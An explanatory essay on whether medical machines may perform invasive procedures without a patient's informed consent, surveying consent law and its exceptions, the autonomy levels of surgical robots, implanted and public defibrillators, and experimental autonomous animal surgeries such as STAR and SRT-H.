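# Medical machines that act without the patient's informed consent: the ethics

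## Informed consent, and when doctors may treat without it

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, but over the past century courts, legislators and professional bodies have worked out when doctors may proceed without it. Informed consent is a capable patient's voluntary agreement to a procedure after hearing what matters about it. Machines are now taking over parts of doctors' work. The ethical questions are whether a machine may ever carry out an invasive procedure on a person who has not agreed to it, and which of the rules for human doctors could cover the machine. An invasive procedure enters or alters the body by cutting, puncturing, delivering an electric shock, or intubating (passing a breathing tube into the windpipe).

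Suppose a cyclist lies unconscious beside a remote road, bleeding into his abdomen. He will die within the hour unless the bleeding stops, and the nearest surgeon is three hours away. A nearby unstaffed medical post has a machine that can open the abdomen and close the torn vessel. Nobody knows who the cyclist is, so nobody can ring his family, and he carries nothing that shows what he wants.

A surgeon who happened to drive past could operate at once, and few people would blame her. Trauma units work this way every day. *How Should Trauma Patients' Informed Consent or Refusal Be Regarded* (Suah and Angelos, 2018) describes patients whose injuries have temporarily impaired their judgement and whose doctors, short of time, presume consent to whatever is medically necessary. But the surgeon may operate only under certain conditions, as an exception to the demanding rule of informed consent.

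### The four principles

Doctors and ethicists mostly argue about such cases in terms that two American ethicists, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook that first appeared in 1979. They work with four principles, and Rudzicz and Saqur (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, explain what each asks of a surgeon:

- Respect for patient autonomy: she honours the patient's choices about treatment, and considers another treatment if the patient turns down the one she thinks best.
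- Non-maleficence: she does no needless harm.
- Beneficence: she tries to do the patient the most good, and takes only those risks that the benefit is worth, given the patient's own goals and values.
- Justice: she treats like cases alike, which becomes hard when an intensive care unit is full and another critically ill patient arrives.

Patient autonomy is a person's authority over what happens to their body. Engineers also use the word "autonomy", but for a machine's independence from its operator. The level of machine autonomy is how much of a procedure the machine plans, decides and carries out without a human.

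Each principle gives rise to a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Beauchamp and Childress do not rank the four principles. On their view, the weight of a duty depends on the circumstances, so no fixed order will suit every case. If beneficence always came first, doctors would be allowed to force a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness who understands that she could die without it and refuses on religious grounds. If non-maleficence always came first, surgeons could never operate, since surgery has to injure the patient a little in order to help. If patient autonomy always came first, a patient far down the waiting list for a kidney could demand the next one.

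Because the principles are unranked, they settle few hard cases. Rudzicz and Saqur call them insufficient and point out that they can themselves create dilemmas. A surgeon resolves these cases by judgement on the spot, but whoever builds a machine has to work out beforehand how it will resolve them, in a form that a computer can use. Rudzicz and Saqur sketch what that form might be. One lists the facts of a case as variables, X = {x₁, …, x_N}: who has a stake in the decision, what the diagnosis is, what each option would probably lead to, what the patient values, and which legal and professional norms apply. One then looks for a function f such that S = f(X) scores one decision above all the others. They leave open whether anyone can calculate ethics in this way, and they do not say where f would come from. Finding f is the hard part, because two careful doctors who agree on every fact in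 X can still disagree about the cyclist's operation, or about the Witness's transfusion, if they weigh the duties differently.

### What makes consent valid

Doctors respect patient autonomy mainly by obtaining consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a structure of consent that matters for machines, in which one party agrees to another party's doing something to them under a certain description. A patient who agrees to an act under one description has therefore not agreed to a different act, even if both would leave the same scar.

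Five elements have to be in place before the agreement counts: capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation.

Capacity is the ability to make a particular treatment decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity when an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision by any means. Retaining the information briefly can be enough. The test applies to one decision at one time, so a patient may be able to decide about a blood test but not about heart surgery, and may regain the ability to decide about surgery by the evening. Doctors must assume that a patient has capacity until a lack of it is established. Before treating a patient as unable to decide, they must take all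 practicable steps to help them do so, and they may not infer incapacity merely because they think a decision is unwise.

In its code of medical ethics, the American Medical Association (AMA, 2022) asks doctors to explain the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including no treatment. People disagree about how much detail this takes, and the law has used three standards. Under the professional standard, doctors disclose what others in their field customarily disclose. Under the reasonable person standard, they disclose what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and under the individual standard, what the particular patient would find relevant, given her own, possibly unusual, view of what is good for her. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from the professional standard. This shift matters for new machines because the profession has no custom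 of explaining a device it has barely used.

Patients do not always understand what they are told. They misread statistics, and people in clinical trials often believe that the trial exists to treat them. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid without understanding. Some hold that a patient who has not understood has not authorised anything. Others think that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so a patient who ignores a clear explanation still gives valid consent. Both sides agree that a doctor who notices that a patient has missed a crucial risk should at least try to explain it again before going ahead.

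Consent is not voluntary if it is coerced. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree. Medical practice is stricter, and even a threat of slight pain would invalidate consent. A patient whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death can still consent voluntarily, because the disease, rather than the doctor, has narrowed the options.

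Authorisation is the element of informed consent that doctors most often forget. Patients authorise a procedure when they intentionally permit it and know that they are doing so, not when they merely go along with a doctor's plan. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) cites a 1982 survey by Louis Harris and Associates that asked American doctors what informed consent meant to them. Only 26 per cent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement. Most thought it meant giving the patient information.

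The same article distinguishes two meanings of informed consent that hospitals easily confuse. In the first sense, it is an autonomous authorisation with all the elements above. In the second, it is an approval that satisfies the rules of an institution or legal system, whatever those rules are. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may authorise an operation in the first sense but lack the legal power to do so in the second. An adult may also sign a valid form without understanding what it permits. The first sense is the one that matters for the ethics of machines, because a hospital could add a line about automated surgery to its consent form and many patients would sign it without reading it.

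The elements of informed consent are requirements for accepting treatment, and the requirements for refusing it are much less demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a capable patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, when there is no time to correct him. Doctors still may not force the operation on him, even though his refusal is badly informed.

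### Schloendorff and the reasons behind the rule

The classic legal statement of the right to consent is the Court of Appeals of New York's *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914). Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. Some weeks later the house physician found a lump, and her doctors told her that they could identify it only by examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination but, by her own account, told the physician, a night nurse and the man who gave her the gas that there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, a surgeon removed a tumour. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and doctors had to amputate some of her fingers.

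Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that it is for a mentally competent adult to decide "what shall be done with his own body". Surgeons who operate without consent, he held, commit an assault and owe damages. He made one exception, for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait for consent.

Schloendorff still lost. She had sued the hospital, and Cardozo held that doctors were not its servants but independent professionals who were solely responsible for the wrong. A New York court dropped that doctrine in 1957. A hospital that owned an operating machine would have had trouble relying on it, since a machine is not an independent professional. The court had only assumed that Schloendorff's story was true, because the trial judge had directed a verdict against her without letting the jury decide. In *The Craze for Legal Proceedings*, Lombardo (2025) uses the hospital's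 archive to show that her story was almost certainly true, and that officials who knew this denied liability under a long-standing policy.

The Schloendorff case is often credited with more than it contains. Louisiana State University's law school notes that it was not the first case to require consent, and that it required only that the patient agree. The duty to inform patients came later. Later readers also tend to overlook that Schloendorff told three people she refused the operation, and it went ahead anyway. A right to refuse does little good if the refusal doesn't affect what the surgeon does, and the same will be true of a machine that has no access to what a patient said the night before.

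There are several explanations of why doctors need a patient's consent even when every expert recommends treatment. One is that consent protects patients, who usually judge their own good better than doctors do. If this were the only reason, a sufficiently good algorithm would weaken the case for asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients may one day refuse treatments that a highly reliable program predicts they would be glad to have had. Another explanation is patient autonomy. It better explains why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood, but it has trouble explaining why they need consent to treat a patient under anaesthetic, who is not trying to do anything that treatment would prevent. Other explanations hold that people own themselves, or that their sense of being a person depends on others staying out of their bodies unless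 they are let in. These explain why an intimate examination without consent is so much worse than a long look at a mole on the cheek, but they explain less well why doctors must also disclose risks.

No single rationale explains the whole consent rule. For invasive procedures, reasons based on bodily integrity carry a good deal of weight, and they apply no matter who is intruding. A forced incision by a stranger seems almost as wrong as one by the patient's own doctor. A machine therefore also needs a justification for intruding without consent, even if it has no relationship with the patient.

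Some procedures require more formal consent than others. For a routine blood draw, holding out an arm is enough, and no signed form is expected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for full and formal consent grows with the risk and impact of the intervention, how contested the values at stake are, how private the part of the body is, and how conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner is. A machine working alone at a roadside has almost no supervision, so on this view it should face a stricter demand for consent than a surgeon in a busy operating theatre.

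### Four ways in which consent can be missing

"Without consent" covers four different situations, and an argument that works in one of them may be worthless in another.

A patient may be unable to give informed consent. The cyclist is unconscious, and others may be confused, in shock or deeply sedated. These patients have neither agreed to treatment nor refused it.

A patient may also refuse treatment, and has the authority to make that decision. Treating them anyway for their own good is paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's benefit. Most of the sympathy people feel for the machine at the roadside disappears if the cyclist was awake ten minutes earlier and told it to keep away.

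Some patients have consented to a different procedure from the one they receive. Schloendorff agreed to an examination and was given an operation, but she had also forbidden the operation, so her case involves refusal too. A clearer example is a surgeon who opens a patient to remove her appendix, finds a diseased ovary and takes that out as well. She had not refused the second removal, because nobody had asked her about it.

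In the last, newer situation, the patient has agreed to the operation without knowing that a machine would decide parts of it. Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, discuss an invented patient, Ms A, who has severe swelling of her arm after breast cancer. Her surgeon proposes to treat it with tissue from her abdomen, which a robot with artificial intelligence would help harvest. Ms A worries that a machine will operate on her at certain points, even though her surgeon stays in the room. Chappell and Teven answer that the surgeon must tell her when the automated parts occur and what the surgeon will be doing meanwhile. If Ms A understands the options and still prefers the older operation, the surgeon should respect that, even if the robot's results are better.

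The patient agreed to an operation under the description "my surgeon will do this", which was false for the part a machine performed. There is some force in the objection that patients rarely know which member of a surgical team makes which cut, and nobody thinks this voids their consent. But the members of a team have all trained as health professionals, so the patient can assume a good deal about how they will respond to something unexpected, which she cannot do with a machine she has never heard of.

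Chappell and Teven go further and suggest that true informed consent may be impossible for a procedure without extensive clinical experience behind it. Here they seem to overreach. Bioethicists generally accept that a patient can validly consent to a treatment whose side effects are still unknown because research is at an early stage, as long as she knows that they are unknown. A surgeon can tell Ms A that the machine has a short record and that even its programmers cannot fully trace its decisions, and Ms A can then decide whether to accept that risk.

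### The recognised exceptions

There are four main grounds on which human doctors may give invasive treatment without the patient's own consent at the time. Each ground applies only if the doctor meets all of its conditions below; otherwise, the doctor needs another ground.

| Ground | Conditions | Who decides, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The decision is urgent; the patient cannot take part in it; no surrogate is available; no known refusal forbids the treatment; the doctor informs the patient or surrogate as soon as possible and seeks consent for whatever follows | The doctor, by what the patient urgently needs |
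| Incapacity, with a surrogate | The patient lacks capacity for this decision; the surrogate is someone the patient chose or, where the law allows, a relative or close associate | The surrogate, by substituted judgment, or by best interests if the patient's views are unknown |
| Incapacity, without a surrogate (England and Wales) | Reasonable steps to establish whether the patient lacks capacity; a reasonable belief that they do; a reasonable belief that the treatment is in their best interests; no valid and applicable advance refusal; any restraint is necessary and proportionate | Whoever gives the treatment, by best interests |
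| Compulsory treatment under statute | The patient belongs to a class that the statute covers; the treatment is of a kind that it allows; officials have followed its procedure | Whoever holds the statutory power |

Doctors may also withhold details that a patient asks not to hear, and the law sometimes lets them withhold facts that would themselves harm the patient. These rules cover disclosure and do not let a doctor operate on someone who has not agreed.

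The cyclist's case falls under the emergency exception. Under the AMA's version, a doctor may begin treatment without prior consent if the decision is urgent, the patient cannot take part in it and the patient's surrogate is unavailable. If the patient left earlier instructions in an advance directive and it is available, it takes precedence. Ethicists often justify the exception by saying that most people in the patient's place would agree to treatment. The permission is temporary. Once treatment has begun, the doctor must inform the patient or the surrogate at the earliest opportunity and ask for consent to any further treatment. If a machine closed the cyclist's vessel and then repaired an old hernia during the same operation, the exception would not cover the hernia repair.

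When a patient lacks capacity and there is time, a surrogate makes the decision for them. The AMA tells doctors to look first for someone the patient appointed, through a durable power of attorney for health care or in some other way, and otherwise for a family member or other close associate. The surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided with capacity. The surrogate can infer this from the patient's preferences in a directive or the medical record, their views about how to live, the way they told their life story, and their attitudes to sickness and particular procedures. Surrogates often guess wrong, but the standard at least directs them toward what the patient would have chosen.

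Some patients have left no such evidence, and some never had capacity at all. For them the surrogate decides by the patient's best interests, taking any known wishes into account. According to the AMA, the surrogate should consider the pain the intervention would cause, the degree and likelihood of benefit, the impairments that might result, and the quality of life as the patient experiences it. If no surrogate is available and the decision can wait, the doctor should consult an ethics committee or a similar body. The doctor should do the same if the surrogate's decision is clearly not what the patient would have chosen, could not reasonably be considered in the patient's interest, or mainly serves someone else.

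The two standards can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an unconscious man needs blood, and his sister knows he would refuse it on religious grounds. Doctors using substituted judgment would withhold the transfusion, while doctors using a best-interests test based only on his medical prospects would give it.

The law is different in England and Wales, where the UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes the patient's best interests the standard throughout. Relatives have a say, but being a relative gives them no power to decide. The only surrogates who can bind the doctor are an attorney whom the patient appointed under a lasting power of attorney and a deputy whom the court appointed. An attorney for health matters must be an individual of at least 18, which excludes a machine. The attorney must also follow the patient's best interests, and may refuse life-sustaining treatment only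 if the power of attorney expressly allows it.

Most treatment of incapacitated adults happens without such a surrogate, under section 5. The person giving the treatment must first take reasonable steps to find out whether the patient has capacity for the decision. When acting, that person must reasonably believe that the patient lacks it and that the treatment is in the patient's best interests. Someone who meets these conditions is in the same legal position as if the patient had been capable and had consented. This protection does not excuse negligence or override a valid advance refusal. Nor does it override a decision that an attorney or deputy makes within their authority, although doctors may give life-sustaining treatment while a court considers a dispute. Force against a resisting patient must be necessary to prevent harm and proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that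 harm.

Section 5 has no separate rule for emergencies. Instead, which steps count as "reasonable" depends on the time available, which may be ten minutes or a week.

Parliament did not define best interests in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* because, according to the official notes, the Act has to cover too wide a range of decisions. The Act instead sets out how to decide. The decision-maker must not rely merely on the patient's age, appearance or condition. They must consider all the relevant circumstances they are aware of, and whether and when the patient is likely to regain capacity. If a decision can safely wait until the patient wakes up, that is a strong reason to wait. The patient should take part as far as is practicable. In decisions about life-sustaining treatment, the decision-maker must not be motivated by a wish to bring about the patient's death. They must also consider the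 patient's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything the patient wrote down while capable, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the patient's choice. Where practicable, they must consult carers, relatives with an interest in the patient's welfare, and anyone the patient named. Under a principle that applies to the whole Act, they must also consider, before acting, whether something less restrictive of the patient's rights and freedom would serve the purpose as well.

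So the English standard includes most of the evidence that substituted judgment relies on, but does not make it decisive. In the case of the man whose sister knows he would refuse blood, a doctor under the Act must give the man's beliefs real weight and may not treat his medical prospects as his only interest.

Much of this cannot be applied to the cyclist, because there is nobody to consult, no document to read and no prospect that he will wake in time. He lacks capacity, he will die without the operation, and nothing suggests that he would object. A passing surgeon could be confident of all that within a minute, and a machine with good sensors might register the same facts. But Parliament gave the protection to a person who takes reasonable steps and "reasonably believes", and it is far from obvious that a machine does either.

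Unlike the other exceptions, compulsory treatment under statute can override the refusal of a patient who has capacity. In England and Wales the main example is the Mental Health Act 1983, under which clinicians may treat a detained patient's mental disorder despite her objection, with extra safeguards for certain treatments. The power does not cover unrelated physical illness, so clinicians could not use it to remove the same patient's gallbladder against her will. Danger to other people can also justify compulsion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy qualifies the consent requirement where third parties are in severe jeopardy, and mentions forced isolation in public health emergencies, though isolating someone is very different from operating on them. No power of this kind applies to the cyclist, who endangers nobody. Still, a legislature could extend this exception to machines more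 easily than the others, because the permission comes from a statute rather than from anyone's estimate of what the patient would have wanted.

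## What medical machines can do to a patient on their own

Machines already cut bone, set drug doses and shock hearts without a person operating them, and a few do so when nobody is asking the patient anything. No surgical robot in hospital use today could open the cyclist's abdomen and close the torn vessel by itself. The more of a procedure a machine plans, selects and carries out, the more closely it resembles the machine at the roadside.

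### Levels of machine autonomy

Researchers mostly use a scale of six levels of autonomy, which Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Medical robotics* because self-driving cars had such a scale and medical robots did not. The examples at levels 0 to 3 below are commercial systems. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, and Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, explain how these systems work.

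| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows the user's commands | The da Vinci, whose instruments move only as a surgeon at a console directs them |
| 1: robot assistance | Guides or restrains a user who keeps continuous control | The MAKO, an arm that the surgeon moves by hand and that resists at the edge of the planned bone cut |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a specific task that a human starts and monitors | The AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet once the treatment map is complete |
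| 3: conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for a human to select or approve, then carries it out without close oversight | The TSolution One, which plans a bone cut for the individual patient and mills the bone while the surgeon watches |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates under a senior surgeon (hypothetical) |
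| 5: full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human | A "robotic surgeon" (hypothetical) |

Lee and colleagues searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records and found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared, or cleared again with new functions, between 2015 and 2023. They rated 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Of the three at level 3, one mills bone, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles.

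The levels are inexact, so telling a patient "this is a level 3 robot" tells her little. Lee and colleagues start at level 1, so they group robots that only copy the surgeon's movements with arms that restrain her hand, whereas the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put bone-milling robots at level 4, but Lee and colleagues put one of them, the TSolution One, at level 3. Yip and Das add that there is little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the MAKO's cutting tool, and that she does so mainly because of what the FDA considered safe to hand over to the robot.

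For consent, separating the choice of a procedure from its execution is more useful. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that divides a machine's work into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. The TSolution One generates a plan for the bone and executes it, but the surgeon approves the plan and watches the cutting. Before that, the patient and her surgeon have agreed that the knee needs replacing, and her consent authorises that choice. A machine alone with the cyclist would have to make this earlier choice too, selecting an abdominal operation over alternatives such as a transfusion or waiting for the surgeon.

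### The implanted defibrillator

Gumbs and colleagues argue that medicine accepted autonomous machines long ago without calling them that. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, then lasers cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. The patient consents to the treatment shortly beforehand, and the surgeon can stop it. The paper's more striking example is the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, which Gumbs and colleagues call "level 5 in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

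The comparison with level 5 is right about supervision and misleading about scope. A robotic surgeon would have to manage a whole operation, while the defibrillator chooses among a handful of responses to one kind of problem. It sits under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire running into the heart, and treats fast rhythms in the heart's lower chambers that can kill within minutes. It works in four steps:

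1. It senses the heart's electrical signal through the wire and measures the time between beats.
2. It classifies the rhythm. If enough beats come faster than a limit that the doctor has programmed, the device treats the rhythm as dangerous, unless other features, such as a gradual onset, point to a harmless cause like exercise.
3. It charges a capacitor, which takes some seconds. For certain rhythms it first tries a burst of rapid pacing, which patients hardly feel and which often makes a shock unnecessary.
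4. It delivers the shock, usually after checking that the rhythm has not corrected itself. Then it goes back to sensing, and shocks again if the rhythm persists.

Patients have often fainted by the fourth step, but those who are awake commonly compare the shock to a kick in the chest.

The device sometimes misclassifies a heart rhythm. Atrial fibrillation, a common and less immediately dangerous disturbance of the upper chambers, can drive the lower chambers fast enough to cross the heart-rate limit. A cracked wire can produce electrical noise that resembles a lethal rhythm. The patient then receives a painful shock she did not need, which doctors call an inappropriate shock. How often this happens depends on the patient and the programming. A higher limit or a longer wait before charging prevents many inappropriate shocks, but it also delays the shock when the danger is real. The doctor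 who sets these numbers has to weigh a needless shock against a late one, months or years before either occurs. Anyone who builds a machine for the roadside faces a larger version of this problem.

Advance consent, a capable person's earlier acceptance of a treatment she may need later, makes all this acceptable. The patient agreed both to the implantation and to what the device would do afterwards. But people consent to an act as it is described to them. A patient who agreed to "a shock whenever the device detects a dangerous rhythm, which it sometimes does wrongly" accepted the risk of mistaken shocks, as she would accept the risk of a drug's side effects. If her doctor told her only that the device "protects the heart", she has not agreed to a violent jolt while she is climbing the stairs.

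### Switching it off

Patients can withdraw this consent. A clinician can turn off the shocks with an external programmer, without surgery, and leave any pacing function running. When time is short, a magnet taped over the implant suspends the shocks of most models for as long as it stays in place. Turning off the shocks comes up most often when a patient is dying of something else, because the device will keep treating her failing heart's rhythms and may shock her repeatedly in her last hours. A patient with capacity who wants the shocks turned off is refusing further treatment, and doctors should respect that like any other refusal. If she has lost capacity, her doctors must rely on an advance refusal, a surrogate or her best interests, depending on local law.

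Turning off a pacemaker is more contested. Some patients' hearts barely beat without one, so death may follow soon after a clinician turns it off, and some clinicians find this uncomfortably close to killing.

Even where the ethics are clear, a patient cannot turn off her implant by telling it to stop. If it is giving her one shock after another, her objection has no effect until someone arrives with a programmer or a magnet. Mary Schloendorff's refusal did not stop her surgeon either, but an implant is not designed to respond to what the patient says, so somebody has to plan in advance how it will be stopped if she objects.

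### Public defibrillators, insulin and sedation

The public defibrillators on the walls of stations and gyms work on a similar principle from outside the body. A bystander sticks two pads on the chest of a man who has collapsed and is not breathing normally. The machine analyses his heart rhythm through the pads and advises for or against a shock. On many models the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock. Fully automatic models give a warning and deliver it without a button press. The man did not consent to any of this in advance, and usually nobody present knows what he would have wanted.

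Push-button defibrillators reverse the division of labour in a machine-assisted knee operation, where the machine carries out the surgeon's decisions. The defibrillator's program determines whether a shock can be given, and a bystander who may have no medical training gives it. Normally the bystander can do so only when the program has found a rhythm that a shock might correct. Only the emergency exception to informed consent, or something close to it, could justify this, and hardly anyone objects, because the patient is dying, cannot answer, and can hardly be left worse off by the shock. However, a public defibrillator cannot detect a refusal, so if the patient wears a bracelet that forbids resuscitation, the bystander has to notice it.

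Closed-loop insulin systems leave the patient far more control. A sensor under the skin estimates her glucose every few minutes, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it through a fine tube, even while she sleeps. Too much insulin can kill her. But she chose the system, usually enters her meals, can see what it is doing, and, when awake, can suspend the pump or take it off within seconds. Her advance consent covers each dose, and she can withdraw that consent without anyone's help.

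Sedation machines take away a patient's control over her treatment as they work. Gültekin, Karabük and Köse (2021), in *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, describe Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson device that adjusted an intravenous sedative according to the patient's breathing, heart rhythm and blood oxygen. The FDA approved it, though the company later stopped selling it. The patient had agreed beforehand, but she became less able to change her mind as the sedation deepened, and a clinician in the room had to watch her for signs of distress.

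### Surgery on animals

None of these machines has to handle soft tissue that moves, bleeds and differs from one patient to the next. Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University built the best-known early robot for that job, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR). In 2022 STAR sewed two ends of a live pig's bowel together by keyhole surgery. Gültekin and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that STAR could join bowel in live animals, and do it better than human surgeons, so the advance in 2022 was working through small incisions. The trade magazine Electronic Specifier overstated it a little by calling the 2022 surgery the first autonomous operation on a live animal. STAR depended on marked tissue, a tightly controlled setting and a fixed plan.

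Krieger's group then replaced the fixed plan with a program that learns from demonstrations. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on the phase of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the tubes that hold the organ in place. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset similar in size and kind to the one they used, divides this phase into 17 tasks.

The program has two layers. The upper layer produces a short instruction in English, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower layer turns that instruction into movements of the robot's arms. The researchers trained the program on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to their project website, *SRT-H* (2025). In some demonstrations, the person at the controls deliberately set up a failure, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how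 to recover.

They then ran the program on eight gallbladders not used in its training. It completed the phase on all eight without human help, though it made mistakes along the way. In one recording, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, but clipped only one after the upper layer issued a correction. Such recovery matters in long procedures because small failure rates compound. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the robot could not retry, it would complete all 17 only about 84 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84).

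Eight successes in eight trials is a good result, but the sample is small. A program that failed 31 per cent of the time would still complete all eight trials in about one set of eight out of twenty. The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing, although the researchers used red dye to imitate blood. Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy", which seems fair, because people had decided that these gallbladders should be clipped and cut, and had laid them out for the robot.

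Other groups have tested their systems on live tissue. The Chinese University of Hong Kong announced that its system had held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) reports appendix removals in live rabbits. Sensors on ordinary hand-held instruments recorded a surgeon's movements in 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. A program trained on these recordings then operated on four other rabbits, using two robot arms to grasp and lift the appendix, bring up the second instrument and cut with an electric current.

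The program finished in three of the four rabbits, after 15 to 34 seconds of control in each. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm at the handover, before the program had moved anything, and the team completed the operation by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

Besides watching, the surgeon positioned the instruments, could take back control at any moment, and pressed a key to tell the program which stage the operation had reached. A separate component was meant to recognise the stage from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's input at only 24.6 per cent of the control steps. So the program could cut off an appendix but could not reliably determine when to cut, which is a smaller-scale case of the distinction between choosing an action and carrying it out.

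Yee and colleagues' simulations also suggest that a program can get worse at operating as it gets better at predicting surgeons' recorded movements. As they let more of the program's vision network adapt to the recordings, its predicted movements came closer to the recorded ones, but the share of trials in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent.

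So far, machines have worked autonomously through complete operations in a supporting role. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes live trials in which a program controlled the camera throughout soft-tissue operations while a surgeon did the cutting.

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, published in July 2026, reports two gallbladder removals in live pigs. The humanoid robots look more independent than any of the systems above, but they were less so, because surgeons steered them remotely (level 0). According to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, a humanoid worked with a human assistant in one operation and with a second humanoid in the other. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery, and both operations took much longer than they would have with a conventional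 surgical robot. The humanoids' appeal is that they are portable, since each weighs about 60 pounds, compared with about 1,800 for a specialised system.

No published study appears to have let a learned program like SRT-H operate on a living person. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. In July, *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) still described level 5 as out of reach. Two robots are borderline cases. The maker of the hair-harvesting robot in Lee and colleagues' review advertises machine learning that maps the follicles. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes a robot that uses artificial intelligence to identify tissue inside the eye and guide the arms, and that a surgeon operated in a first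 human trial.

### What a machine could do for the cyclist

Suppose the roadside post had today's best machines, and the cyclist was somehow already on the table with sensors attached. A monitor could register his falling blood pressure and racing heart, and software could flag a probable haemorrhage. If his heart stopped, a defibrillator, the one machine that people already let act on strangers without their consent, could analyse the rhythm. It would probably withhold the shock, and would be correct to do so, because a heart that stops from blood loss is seldom in a rhythm that a shock can correct.

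The operation is well beyond any of them. SRT-H learned to do roughly one part of it, putting a clip on a tube, but on an exposed organ with its tubes in roughly the expected place. The cyclist's machine would have to anaesthetise a man who is close to death, open his abdomen, clear away the blood, find the torn vessel, and work out whether closing it would cut off the supply to an organ. None of the experimental systems above has done any of this, even in an animal. They also play no part in deciding whether to operate, and they can't check whether the patient has refused, either on a card in his wallet or aloud before he passed out.

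Partial automation is more realistic. Yang, Kang and colleagues consider the emergency removal of a clot from a brain artery, a procedure that patients far from a large hospital often wait too long for. They would automate mainly the hardest part, steering the catheter up to the brain. Local staff would open the artery, the machine would propose a plan for each subtask, and a clinician, possibly a remote one, would approve it. An unstaffed post has no one to do the local work. Michael Yip, one of the engineers behind the humanoid operations, suggests sending such robots to remote communities and to search and rescue sites. If the post had one of these robots and a good connection, a surgeon in a distant city might eventually be able to examine the cyclist and operate on him. She would then judge that this is an emergency, and the usual conditions would apply to her much as they would to the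 surgeon who happened to drive past. The machine would have to act alone only if the connection failed or no surgeon was free to take the call.

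## Whether the emergency exception can cover a machine

Legislators and professional bodies wrote the emergency exception for people giving treatment, so its wording does not cover a machine at the roadside post that is cut off from every remote surgeon. A legislature could change the wording, but whether it should do so depends on why the exception exists. The usual justifications are that the patient would have agreed, that somebody had to act, and that people who can save a life ought to save it.

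### Doctors who use AI on patients who cannot consent

Emergency doctors already face a milder version of the problem when software helps them sort unconscious patients by urgency or read their scans. The literature on this problem is small. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Ethics in Emergency Medicine Resource Toolkit* (2026) lists one recent journal article on AI, by Kenneth Iserson of the University of Arizona.

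*Informed consent for artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (Iserson, 2023) argues that doctors should discuss with patients whether to use AI in their care. Iserson thinks that to do so, a doctor must know how the system works, whether it is understandable and trustworthy, what errors it makes, how to settle a disagreement with it, whether the patient's data are secure, whether anyone has validated it, and whether it is biased. An unconscious patient can't have this discussion. According to *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (Bignami, Berdini and Bellini, 2026), Iserson holds that AI-assisted decisions should then follow the existing legal exceptions for emergency care, so that privacy rules do not delay life-saving treatment.

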